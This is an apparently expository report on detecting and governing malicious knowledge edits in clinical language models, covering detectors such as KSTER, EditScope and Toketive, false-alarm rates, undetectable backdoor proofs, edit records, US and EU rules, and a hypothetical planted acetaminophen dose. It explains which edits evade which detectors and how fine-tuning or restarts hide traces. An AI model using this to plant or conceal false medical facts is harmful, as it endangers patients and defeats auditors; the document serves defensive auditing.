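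In batches of 10, 50 and 100 edits made with MEMIT and AlphaEdit on GPT-J, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, KSTER recovered on average between 93% and 100% of the edited subjects. Comparing the two models' outputs worked much less well for large batches. With MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B on CounterFact, a set of false general-knowledge facts, this comparison found 96% of the subjects in batches of 10 but only 68% in batches of 100.

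KSTER requires both copies of the model, knowledge of the editing method and an estimate of $C$. The estimate is easy to get, since 100 samples of ordinary text were enough for MEMIT. An auditor who doesn't know the editing method could reasonably try the common ones in turn.

The candidate list matters more, because Sun and colleagues always included the true subjects in theirs. A hospital could use its list of drugs and diagnoses as candidates. If the edited subject isn't on the list, the method will still rank the names, and the top one will be wrong. A low score for the top name would warn that the edited subject may be missing.

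KSTER also has a second stage, which guesses what the edit said about the subject. It compares the models' uncertainty about the next token, measured by the entropy $H$, for many candidate sentences:

$$\text{score} = \frac{H_{\text{before}} - H_{\text{after}}}{H_{\text{after}}}$$

(The full formula adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) If an edit reduces a sentence's entropy from 2 to 0.01, the sentence scores 199, while a drop from 2 to 1.9 scores about 0.05. After 100 MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B, the right sentence ranked first in 51% of cases on CounterFact and in the top 20 in 94%. On zsRE, a set of questions and answers, the figures were 33% and 76%.

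The method sometimes failed on similar sentences. For the band Anaal Nathrakh, it ranked "was developed in" and "was formulated in" above the correct "was created in". It also failed on some edits that raised the model's uncertainty instead of lowering it. The score may also be weak for basic medical facts, such as what insulin treats, because an unedited model already has little uncertainty about them and an edit can't lower it much further.

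An auditor with both copies of the model can usually skip this stage. Once KSTER has flagged acetaminophen, the auditor can more simply ask both copies a few dozen questions about the drug and see which answers differ.

### When somebody trained or compressed the model after the edit

Sun and colleagues compared the weights before and after editing, without fine-tuning or compression in between. In practice, a fine-tuner or converter may have changed the file since. SVD then applies to the sum of all the changes:

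$$D = D_{\text{edit}} + D_{\text{training}} + D_{\text{rounding}}$$

Suppose the later work changed each of the 67 million entries in GPT-J's matrix by a random amount, typically 0.001. The largest singular value of this noise would be about 0.19. An edit with a singular value of 2 would still stand out, although it would make up only about 6% of the total squared change. An edit with a singular value of 0.05 would be hidden by the noise.

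Fine-tuning makes an edit harder to find than random noise does, because it changes weights in patterns that have large singular values of their own. An auditor might mistake one of these patterns for an edit, or overlook the edit among them. Rounding errors from compression are closer to random, but rounding to 4 bits makes them large.

The best solution is to exclude the later step's changes from the comparison. For compression, the auditor can compress the clean copy in the same way and compare the results. For fine-tuning, the auditor can ask for the checkpoint from just before training and compare it with the base model. This misses edits made during or after training, which call for a second comparison, against the fine-tuner's own finished file.

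A model can keep giving the false answer even after the edit's trace is hidden. Cheng and colleagues found that nearly all MEMIT edits in GPT-J still worked after full fine-tuning. An editor can also deliberately disguise an edit's signature, so a difference that points to no plausible subject still needs an explanation.

### What is possible without a clean copy

An auditor may have no reference copy because the vendor won't name its base model, or because the publisher's own release is under suspicion. Three published methods are designed for this situation and differ in what the auditor must already have.

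| | Hidden-state classifier | EditScope | Toketive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question it helps to answer | Did someone edit this fact? | What new answer did someone plant? | Did someone edit this fact, and what was the old answer? |
| What the auditor must already know | The suspected fact, and the likely editing method | Which matrix someone edited, and the likely editing method | The suspected fact |
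| Examples for training | Edited and unedited facts, usually from a similar model | 600 edited matrices with known answers | None |
| Access to the model | Internal vectors or output probabilities | Weights | Internal vectors, and control over how the text becomes tokens |

### A classifier for suspected facts

In *Has this Fact been Edited?*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a program to distinguish edited facts from those a model had learned in its original training. They edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with four methods, using 1,000 facts from each of two collections. They then asked about edited and unedited facts without reusing the wording of the edits, since an auditor would not know it.

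For each question, researchers recorded the hidden states, which are the vectors the network computes while answering, and the probabilities of the next tokens. AdaBoost, a standard method that combines many simple rules, learned to separate edited facts from unedited ones using these numbers.

Unusually high probability is an important clue that a fact has been edited, because editing methods tend to make the new answer much more probable than the alternatives. ROME and MEND raised probabilities the most. MALMEN, which edits many facts at once, raised them the least, so its edits may be harder to detect. In medicine, this clue may be weaker for well-known facts, because a good model should already assign a very high probability to a fact such as insulin treating high blood sugar.

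Training the classifier requires known edits, but an auditor doesn't know which edits, if any, a suspect model contains. If the suspect is one version of an open model, Youssef and colleagues suggest deliberately editing another version and training the classifier on those edits. They report that the classifier needed few examples and kept its performance in this setting.

The auditor still has to choose which editing method to imitate. Mao and colleagues trained a similar classifier on GPT-2 XL for EditRisk-Bench, and it detected ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy. But such classifiers need training for each method and generalise poorly to methods outside their training data. This is a serious limitation, because an attacker can pick a new method or modify an old one. A negative result is therefore evidence only against the kinds of edit used to train the classifier.

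Mao and colleagues could also use output probabilities alone to detect false facts supplied in the prompt. A hospital could in principle use that approach on a hosted model, if the provider returns probabilities. Youssef and colleagues did not try to detect facts planted by fine-tuning.

### Reading the planted answer from the matrix

EditScope, from *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, does not need a suspected fact. It uses the model as a decoder that turns an edited matrix into the planted answer:

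1. The auditor adds five meaningless tokens to the model's vocabulary. These replace the question and never change.
2. The auditor puts an edited matrix, whose planted answer is known, into the model.
3. Training adjusts other weights in the model, usually those in the same layer, until the model responds to the meaningless tokens with the planted answer.
4. The auditor repeats this with 600 edited matrices, each with a different edit.
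5. The auditor inserts the suspect matrix and reads the output.

Youssef and colleagues tested this on 300 further edits that used the same 20 relations as the training edits, such as a person's native language or employer. They also tested it on 330 edits that used 11 relations not in the training edits.

| Editing method and model | Same relations | Unseen relations |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-J | 97.60% | 94.42% |
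| ROME, Llama-3-8B | 96.47% | 91.21% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 91.20% | 87.45% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 91.19% | 83.35% |
| MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 66.19% | 61.21% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B | 2.83% | 0.08% |

EditScope's results on ROME edits are impressive, but it fails almost completely on AlphaEdit. Youssef and colleagues explain that ROME makes the planted answer far more prominent in the matrix than ordinary facts, while AlphaEdit avoids this. The subtitle of their ICLR 2026 version, *A Study on Rank-One Model Edits*, fairly describes the edits on which EditScope works best.

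The output is also only part of the planted fact. An auditor who reads "hypoglycaemia" would quickly suspect a diabetes drug, but "8,000" could be the dose of almost any drug. Youssef and colleagues trained a second classifier to guess the relation, for example whether the edit concerned an employer or a birthplace. For Llama-3-8B, it was right 92.4% of the time with two possible relations and 26.6% of the time with 30, where guessing would be right about 3.6% of the time. The classifier might help an auditor tell whether an edit concerns a dose or an indication, but not pick the relation from a long list.

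### Where EditScope's training edits come from

Youssef and colleagues describe EditScope as a method for auditors who do not have the original weights, but they made its 600 training matrices by editing the original model one fact at a time. An auditor who can do that already has a clean copy of the matrix. Subtracting the clean copy from the suspect matrix would be simpler and would also work for AlphaEdit.

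The auditor could instead make the training edits in the suspect model. Each training matrix would then contain both the new edit and the unknown malicious one. The decoder might learn to ignore the malicious edit, which is the one the auditor wants to read, because it would be the same in all 600 examples. Nobody appears to have tested this. Another model from the same family would not be an obvious substitute either, because its weights are different.

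For now, EditScope is better evidence of how much a ROME edit reveals than a practical tool for a hospital without a reference copy.

Youssef and colleagues also tried simpler checks that need no training edits. One applies SVD to the edited matrix itself instead of to its difference from a clean copy. In GPT-2 XL, the largest component pointed in nearly the same direction as the edit, with a similarity of 0.98 (1 is identical). The similarity was 0.77 for GPT-J and only 0.20 for Llama-3-8B. In Llama-3-8B, the matrix's own structure hides the edit, which is why subtracting a clean copy helps so much.

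Auditors can also check whether the rows of a weight matrix have become more similar. ROME edits increased this similarity more than 175-fold for one relation in GPT-2 XL but did not significantly change it in Llama-3-8B. An auditor who tested this method only on older models would be far too confident in it.

A third check showed a difference in Llama-3-8B. Youssef and colleagues removed up to 15 of the largest SVD components from a matrix, which can also partly undo an edit, and counted how many different continuations the model gave for each of 100 Wikipedia extracts. The average was 1.84 for edited matrices and 1.36 for unedited ones in Llama-3-8B, and 2.46 and 1.37 in GPT-J. The check requires neither a suspected fact nor training, but the auditor has to know what count is normal for the matrix. The researchers had the unedited model and could measure this. An auditor without a clean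 copy could only compare the suspect matrix with those in neighbouring layers, and the researchers did not test how well that works.

### Splitting the same question into different tokens

Most text can be split into tokens in many ways. "Insulin" might be one token, or "ins" and "ulin", or seven single letters. The model's software always uses the same standard split, so editing methods fit the new answer to that split. With an unusual split, the model may still process the question correctly but return the answer from before the edit.

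*The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a copy of Llama 3 that had been edited with AlphaEdit to name George R.R. Martin as the author of *1984*. The model named Martin when the sentence was split into tokens in the standard way, but it named George Orwell, the real author, with one unusual split and Michael Moorcock with another.

Across five models with 8 to 13 billion weights, six datasets and six methods for editing or removing knowledge, 38.6% of unusual splits of the subject into tokens brought back the old answer. The algebra of rank-one edits suggests that this happens because an unusual split gives the subject a different key, which receives only part of the correction.

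Baser and colleagues built a method called Toketive on this effect:

1. Ask about the suspected fact with the standard split, and record the answer and the subject's internal vector about a third of the way through the network.
2. Try random splits, and keep 20 whose vectors are moderately similar to the standard one, with a cosine similarity between 0.3 and 0.5.
3. Count how many of the 20 still give the standard answer. If fewer than 10% do, treat the fact as edited.
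4. For a fact that appears edited, collect 50 splits with a similarity of at least 0.7, discard those that give the planted answer, and take the most common remaining answer as the original.

The method requires no training and no knowledge of the editing method. Its average F1 score was 84.2%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged facts that someone really edited, with recall, the share of edited facts that the method flagged:

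$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

When the researchers chose splits by how different the tokens looked instead of by internal vectors, the score was only 66.7%. Toketive's first guess at the original answer was right 60.9% of the time, and its first five guesses included the original answer 74.5% of the time. If a model stated a limit of 8,000 milligrams, recovering an original answer of 4,000 would persuade an auditor more than a classifier score would.

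The six methods included MEMIT and AlphaEdit but not ROME. The detection scores are averages over all six, so they don't show how well Toketive handles edits made with AlphaEdit, where EditScope fails. The researchers used only facts that the original model knew and edits that had succeeded. They set the 10% threshold on one combination of model, method and dataset and kept it for the other 179, so they are less likely to have tuned it to the test data.

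Toketive probably works less well on facts planted by fine-tuning, which Baser and colleagues excluded from the main tests. In a separate experiment on Llama 3, unusual splits recovered the old answer 32% of the time after MEMIT but 8% after fine-tuning.

Rare drug names may also cause false alarms. The method treats a fact as edited when the standard answer disappears under unusual splits, but a weakly learned fact could disappear for the same reason. Nobody has measured this for drugs. A legitimate correction would also trigger the method, so the auditor needs the vendor's record of authorised edits.

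To use Toketive, an auditor needs a model that accepts chosen tokens and exposes its internal vectors, which normally rules out a hosted service. The detection step can take up to 6,000 short runs per fact, though it stops once it has 20 suitable splits.

### Why most alarms are false

The published tests used roughly equal numbers of edited and unedited facts. In a real model, nearly all facts are unedited, so at the same error rates, a larger share of alarms would be false.

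Suppose a model states 10,000 medical facts and someone has edited one. A detector has 95% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 95% of edited facts, and it also flags 5% of unedited ones. On average, it will flag

$$9{,}999 \times 0.05 \approx 500$$

unedited facts and 0.95 edited ones. The chance that any particular alarm is right is

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 500} \approx 0.2\%$$

The detector is still useful in a limited way, because it has narrowed 10,000 facts to about 500 that probably include the edited one. But a single alarm does not justify accusing a vendor of tampering.

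Toketive would produce more false alarms than this. In most of the tests by Baser and colleagues, it flagged between 7% and 17% of unedited facts, averaging about 12%. Over 10,000 facts, that would be about 1,200 false alarms.

Checking the answers against a guideline first helps, because a harmful edit makes an answer wrong. If 500 answers are wrong, including the edited one, the auditor can run the detector on only those. A detector with a 5% false-positive rate would raise about 25 false alarms, which a pharmacist could review in an afternoon. This assumes that the detector is no more likely to flag ordinary errors than correct answers, which may be optimistic, because models are often less confident in their wrong answers.

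Running the same detector again wouldn't help much, because it would tend to repeat its mistakes. A different kind of evidence would help more, such as the model contradicting itself when the tester reverses the question. If the model's weights should be identical to those of a clean copy, comparing the two avoids the problem, because it takes only one comparison and any difference is real.

### Backdoors that no test can find

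A better detector could reduce these errors, but no detector can find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), under assumptions similar to those behind encryption and digital signatures.

One construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" uses a digital signature as the trigger. The altered model behaves normally unless part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, in which case it gives the attacker's chosen output. Only the holder of the private key can create such an input. Nobody else can feasibly find, by querying the models, even one input on which the clean and altered versions disagree. Someone who inspects the weights might still notice the part of the network that checks signatures.

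Another construction defeats inspection of the weights in certain simple networks, where some of the weights are random numbers that training never changes. The attacker draws these numbers from a specially designed distribution that creates a backdoor. Even someone with all the weights and the training data could not tell these numbers from ordinary random ones without solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

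Ordinary knowledge edits can still be detected. A ROME edit leaves a clear algebraic pattern, and the proof about undetectable backdoors in weights does not cover transformers trained in the usual way. But the proof does mean that an auditor shouldn't believe a vendor who claims its scanner can certify any model as free of backdoors.

A clean copy still helps when somebody has altered an honest release, because the weights must then differ somewhere.

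### What years of backdoor detection found

The US intelligence programme TrojAI spent several years developing and testing backdoor detectors. Reese and colleagues' report on the programme covers two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in a model's weights. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave.

Weight analysis usually requires training a detector on a collection of similar models, some clean and some with known backdoors. Research programmes can build such collections, but a hospital with one suspect model would find it expensive. The detector would also have the weakness that Mao and colleagues found, because the auditor has to guess what kind of tampering to include in the collection.

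Trigger inversion can also find "natural" Trojans, which are inputs that act like triggers in models nobody has tampered with. Reese and colleagues report that these are common enough to matter. Finding a strange phrase that makes a clinical model recommend a dangerous dose is a good reason to stop using the model, but it doesn't show that an attacker put the behaviour there.

### No published test on medical facts

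None of these methods appears to have a published test on planted medical facts. Sun and colleagues used CounterFact and zsRE. Youssef and colleagues used the same two collections for the classifier, and for EditScope they used CounterFact and a set they built from YAGO, a general-knowledge database. Baser and colleagues used six general datasets. EditRisk-Bench includes a few medical items, but Mao and colleagues do not report detection results for them.

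Subtraction and SVD should work as well on medical edits as on others, because they don't depend on what the edited fact is about. The other methods are less certain to carry over. Many important medical facts are numbers, and several drugs may share the same maximum dose, so a recovered answer would identify the subject less clearly. EditScope was slightly less accurate on the YAGO set, which has longer answers, and medical answers are often long too. Related drugs may also have similar keys, so KSTER might return one of them instead of the edited drug.

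The 1,025 false biomedical facts that Han and colleagues planted would make a good test set, especially with an equal number of unedited facts about the same drugs. Meanwhile, a hospital or auditor can run a small trial. One person edits 50 drug facts in a spare copy of the model that is never used for patients, and another runs the detector on those facts and several hundred others without knowing which are which. The trial would give the detector's error rates for that model and editing method, but not for a method the attacker kept private.

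## Authorising changes and keeping records that regulators can audit

An auditor can find an edit in a clinical model by comparing it with a clean copy, but a vendor's correction and an attacker's insertion of a false dose can look alike in the weights. Checking the new answer against a guideline shows whether it is right, but not who made the change, whether anyone approved it, or what else they meant to change. To establish those facts, the auditor needs a record made at the time of the edit.

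### What an edit record should contain

In 2022, the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel on preventive care, recommended against starting low-dose aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke in people aged 60 or older. Its 2016 advice had left the decision to the individual for some people in their sixties. Suppose a vendor finds that its model still gives the 2016 advice and corrects it with a ROME edit. The table shows what the vendor might record. The staff, hashes and test results are invented. The starting file, b209, is the fine-tuned model from the earlier four-step example.

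| Entry | Aspirin update |
|---|---|
| Reason | The Task Force's 2022 recommendation, with a hash of the exact document |
| Intended change | From "individual decision" for some people aged 60 to 69 to "do not start" for everyone aged 60 or older |
| Answers that must not change | Aspirin after a heart attack, aspirin in children, advice for people under 60, doses of other blood thinners |
| People | A pharmacist requested the edit, a cardiologist approved it, one engineer made it and another released it |
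| Files | b209 became 5ad3, and the packaged product e86d became 90bc |
| Method | ROME on one named matrix, with the program version, the settings and the edit itself |
| Pass marks, set beforehand | At least 38 of 40 questions on the new advice, and no unexplained change in 2,000 high-risk facts |
| Results | 39 of 40, and one changed high-risk answer, which the cardiologist reviewed and accepted |
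| Earlier attempts | Two, both rejected because they changed advice on aspirin after a heart attack |
| Legal basis | The item in the manufacturer's authorised change plan that covers this update |
| Release | Date, hospitals that received it, and location of the old version |
| Signatures | One from each person, covering that person's own entries |

The vendor should set the pass marks before making the edit, so that it can't choose them to fit the results. The record should include failed attempts, because medical edits made in good faith often fail, as Chen and colleagues found. A vendor that reports only successes may have tried many edits until one happened to pass.

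For an auditor, the most useful entry is the edit itself. A ROME edit is small enough for the record to hold all of it. If the recorded column is $a$ and the recorded row is $b^T$, the auditor calculates

$$E = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}} - ab^T$$

for the edited matrix. $E$ should be zero apart from rounding, and every other matrix should be unchanged. Suppose the engineer who makes the aspirin edit also plants an 8,000-milligram acetaminophen limit in the same matrix. The model would still pass every aspirin question, but $E$ would now contain the acetaminophen edit on its own. The auditor could then use KSTER, Sun and colleagues' method, to look for the drug it concerns.

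Fine-tuning is harder to audit this way, unless the vendor used LoRA and kept the added matrices in a separate file. The vendor can record hashes of the training data, the program and the starting checkpoint, but the auditor has to rely more on testing the model's answers. The vendor should also record changes to the system prompt and the retrieved documents.

An edit can be bad even if its record is complete. Someone could forge a guideline, enter a false dose as a correction and get a hurried colleague to approve the change. The approver should therefore get the guideline directly from its publisher, and should never be the person who makes the edit. The vendor should also send each hospital a copy of the record with the update, so that if anyone later rewrote the vendor's copy, it would no longer match the hospitals' copies.

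### US rules on changing a medical device

The main binding US rule on tampering is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress enacted in December 2022, according to Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025). It covers "cyber devices", which are broadly medical devices with software that can connect to the internet. The manufacturer's duties include maintaining processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and supplying a software bill of materials, according to MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Cybersecurity Premarket Submission Deficiencies* (2026). Failing to comply is a prohibited act.

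If a single employee can alter a model unnoticed, the manufacturer hardly seems to be providing "reasonable assurance". But section 524B does not mention model weights, so a manufacturer might list the software that runs the model and leave out the model's hash.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, also publishes advisory guidance. Even the cybersecurity recommendations are non-binding, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026). The FDA documents that matter most for edited models are *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

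| Subject of the guidance | Date and status | Relation to binding law |
|---|---|---|
| Change control plans | Final, August 2025 | Advice on writing a plan. Once FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new submission for each |
| Cybersecurity | Final, February 2026. Replaced the version of June 2025 | Advice on meeting section 524B, which is binding |
| AI-enabled device software | Draft, January 2025, marked "Not for implementation" | Proposed advice on what to submit to FDA and how to manage a device throughout its life |
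| Clinical decision support | Final, January 2026 | FDA's reading of a law that excludes some software from the definition of a device |

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get future updates authorised in advance. FDA recommends that the plan describe the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. FDA's guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

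The aspirin correction might fit a plan to update preventive advice whenever a named panel revises it, using a named editing method and fixed tests. Replacing the base model probably would not fit. An auditor can compare each edit record with the plan and ask for an explanation of any edit the plan does not cover. This works only if the plan is specific, because almost any edit would fit a plan to "improve clinical accuracy".

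A law passed in 2016 excludes clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a device if it meets four conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists one of them: the software must be meant to let health professionals review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on it. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that FDA revised its reading of the law without asking for public comment. The FDA commissioner presented the revision as a way to promote innovation in AI, although the revised guidance does not specifically mention AI.

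Reviewing the basis for a recommendation protects patients only if that basis is reliable. Han and colleagues' edited models generated details that supported the planted facts, so a clinician who read only the model's explanation could find support for the error. A link to the original guideline would protect patients much better. Section 524B does not apply to software outside the device definition, so a hospital that wants edit records for such a product must require them in the contract.

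In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI that covers risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). In *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, Taylor (2026) reports that the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027 include drafting guidance on generative AI and finalising the 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices.

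### EU rules, and when they apply

The EU's AI Act addresses tampering more directly. The European Commission's *Article 15* sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. These systems must resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, they must also have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning. The article describes model poisoning as manipulation of pre-trained components used in training.

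If a vendor fine-tunes a base model without knowing it has been edited, the case fits the description of model poisoning. An intruder who edits the finished model on a hospital's server is an unauthorised third party. But an employee with permission to change the weights may be neither unauthorised nor a third party, so a manufacturer could read the article as mainly about outsiders. This is an inference from the wording, and courts or regulators may read the article more broadly.

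Article 15 does not specify how much resistance to tampering is enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses the difficulty of putting the article into practice and the gap between its legal terms and machine learning research. Technical standards should eventually supply the detail, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

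Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, current logs typically contain inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors.

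An attacker can edit a model's weights without changing its version number, so the version number is weak evidence of which weights produced an answer. The system should also log a hash of the loaded weights each time it starts and at intervals afterwards. An investigator could then narrow down which patients received answers from an altered model.

None of these AI Act duties applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them by a year, to August 2, 2028. A system already on the market by then has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Correcting one fact probably would not count, so a vendor could keep editing an older clinical model for years without coming under Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those in some public hospitals, must comply by August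 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

The duties might also become narrower, because the Commission must specify by August 2, 2027 which AI Act requirements it will limit for products where product-specific laws give equivalent protection.

For now, the main binding EU law on these products is the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. It requires manufacturers to consider information security when developing software and to state the security measures the software needs, including protection against unauthorised access. It predates today's language models and does not mention model weights. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* concludes that AI devices fall under both this regulation and the AI Act's high-risk rules. But the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend the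 device rules and the AI Act's list of product laws, which could change that overlap.

International advice is more specific about model files but is not legally binding. In 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from other countries advised developers to share hashes or signatures of model files as soon as training ends. The G7 group's voluntary list also includes a model's hash and lineage. For medical products, RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* describes US and UK regulators as still developing frameworks better suited to generative AI.

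### General chatbots and models built in hospitals

US and EU medical device rules depend heavily on what a developer intends its product to do. A physician can ask a general chatbot for a drug's maximum dose even if its developer never offered it as a medical device. In that case, no device regulator has reviewed the chatbot's clinical answers, and the hospital has no right to see its edit records. Article 55 of the EU AI Act places cybersecurity duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, but it does not require them to check the drug doses their models give. A hospital can reduce the risk by giving staff an approved tool with proper records, though some staff will probably keep using the chatbot they know.

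Hospitals also build models for their own patients. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, argues that Congress should create a separate regulatory framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He opposes both treating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. In *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, RAPS reports that three experts it interviewed support the plan.

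At a small hospital, one engineer might request, make and approve the same edit. A pharmacist from another hospital could approve the edits instead, which would cost little if the hospital makes only a few each year.

### When an upstream supplier changes the base model

A vendor can document all its own edits and still deliver altered answers if the supplier of its base model changes that model. This is more of a problem with hosted models, because the supplier can replace the weights without the vendor downloading anything. An FDA-authorised change plan covers the vendor's planned changes and does not by itself oblige the supplier to follow it. The vendor therefore needs a contract with the supplier that fixes the model version and requires notice before any change.

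The amended AI Act will require part of this. The maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model will have to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker needs to comply. The 2026 amendment added fines for breaking this rule. Publishers of free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt. It is unclear how the rule will work when a maker downloads a model from a public repository, since the publisher may not know that the maker exists.

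When a company turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one, the original supplier must provide technical documentation, known limitations and access for testing. The supplier has no such duty if it clearly stated that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. A medical developer should check for that statement before building on a general system, because the statement could leave it without its best source of evidence about the model.

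### Auditors who cannot see the weights

Auditors need the weights for their strongest checks, but they may have no clear right to them. Article 74 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, gives market surveillance authorities (the public bodies that check products on sale) full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data. They can also get the source code if they give reasons and meet certain conditions. These provisions do not mention the weights, and a ROME edit changes the weights directly, so it would not appear in the training data or the source code.

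Notified bodies, the organisations that assess higher-risk devices before sale, have a clearer right of access. The amended Act still lets them examine the trained model and its parameters, but only if they give reasons and other checks have proved insufficient. Examining the model could reveal an edit in the version the manufacturer submits, but not one that somebody later makes on a hospital's server.

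Manufacturers have reason to guard the weights, because anyone with a copy can run the model or sell it. But an auditor doesn't need to take a copy away. The manufacturer could load the approved and current versions on its own machine, and the auditor could bring the comparison program and a set of secret questions. The auditor would leave with the hashes, a list of the changed matrices, the rank of each change and the answers. The auditor could check that the manufacturer had loaded the version in use by comparing its hash with the hash of the copy on a hospital's server.

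Records of edits that remove personal data can themselves be sensitive, because of the privacy risk that Sun and colleagues described. Only an auditor bound by confidentiality should receive the full numbers for such an edit, while hospitals should receive the hashes, a general description and the test results.

### How strict the duties should be

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments on its discussion paper, with widely differing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It supports judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the EU's AI Act demands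 too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment only provided more time. According to the amendment, compliance has been a heavier burden than expected.

Most of the cost of edit records comes from clinicians' time, not from hashing or storage. If a pharmacist spent two hours reviewing each of the 1,709 guideline changes that Zeng and colleagues collected, the reviews would take about 3,400 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. Slow approval can also harm patients, because the model keeps giving outdated advice in the meantime. One way to limit the work is to apply the Chamber's two factors. Doses and contraindications could get full tests and separate approval, while changes with little effect on treatment could get a shorter review.

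The case for mandatory records is that voluntary ones are likely to be missing where they matter most, because a supplier with poor controls has little reason to publish evidence of them. Barrit and colleagues' trial suggests that physicians will miss many of the errors that result from poor controls. Mandatory records would also help honest vendors, who otherwise have no easy way to show that an unexpected change was a legitimate correction.

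A reasonable minimum would be a hash for every released version and a record of every edit. This minimum should apply to all clinical products, including decision support software that is not legally a medical device. Regulators could inspect the weights only when the records, the files and the model's answers don't agree. An attacker could still edit a model under these rules, but an auditor who found an unrecorded change would have grounds to demand an explanation.

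## Responding when an edit is suspected

When a clinical model gives a wrong dose, nobody can tell at first whether the cause was an edit or an ordinary error. The first steps have to protect patients in either case and preserve the evidence that would show which it was.

Official advice on responding to a suspected edit is recent and fairly general. The main US document is the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cybersecurity Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026), published in June. The College of American Pathologists' *New guide addresses cybersecurity risks in health care AI* (2026) describes the council's cybersecurity group as a government-recognised industry body. The group is not a regulator, and its advice is not binding. The guide covers deliberate tampering with a model, but its response template leaves hospitals to write the detailed steps. The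 council's *Health Sector Publishes Previews to AI Cybersecurity Guidances* (2025) lists plans for a separate playbook on recovering from AI incidents, but the council does not appear to have published it yet.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital runs an open model with eight billion weights on its own server, as an assistant that answers about 2,000 questions a day. At 14:00 on June 22, a pharmacist sees an order for 1,000 milligrams of paracetamol (acetaminophen) every three hours, or 8,000 milligrams a day, which is twice the limit for a healthy adult. The physician had asked the assistant about the dose, and it had answered that the dose was "within the daily maximum".

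### The first half hour

The pharmacist stops the order and files a report in the hospital's safety system. An on-call specialist asks the assistant for the limit ten times and gets 8,000 milligrams every time. The hospital's formulary lists 4,000, and that repeated mismatch is enough reason to act.

By 14:30, staff have blocked access to the assistant for all questions, because someone who changed one dose could have changed others. Clinicians switch to the formulary and a pharmacists' phone line. The guide recommends testing a fallback like this at least once a year.

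The pharmacy also lists every current inpatient with a paracetamol order above 4,000 milligrams a day. This can't wait for the investigation, because poisoning may cause few symptoms on the first day and the antidote works best when given early.

### Saving the evidence before a restart

Staff should block the assistant at the login screen and leave the server running. The guide tells hospitals to preserve the weights, configuration and logs before any repair. It does not specifically mention the copy of the weights in the server's memory, which is the easiest evidence to lose.

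An engineer might instead restart the server, as support staff often do with a faulty program. If the edit existed only in memory, restarting erases the evidence, and the server will load the clean file and answer 4,000 again. The team will probably blame a random error and put the assistant back into service, and the intruder can repeat the edit. Reloading the model without restarting the machine also erases the evidence, because the new weights overwrite the edited ones. Reinstalling the product can overwrite an altered file too, and some servers discard their local logs when they restart.

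The team should first disconnect the server from the internet and the management network, so that an intruder can't remove the edit remotely. It can then save the evidence in this order:

1. The model's answers to the paracetamol question and a few dozen others, with the exact settings and probabilities.
2. The contents of the graphics processor's memory and main memory, including the loaded libraries and the system prompt.
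3. The logs of answers, logins, file changes and software updates, which the server may delete automatically after a set time.
4. The model folder, the installed libraries and the documents the assistant retrieves.

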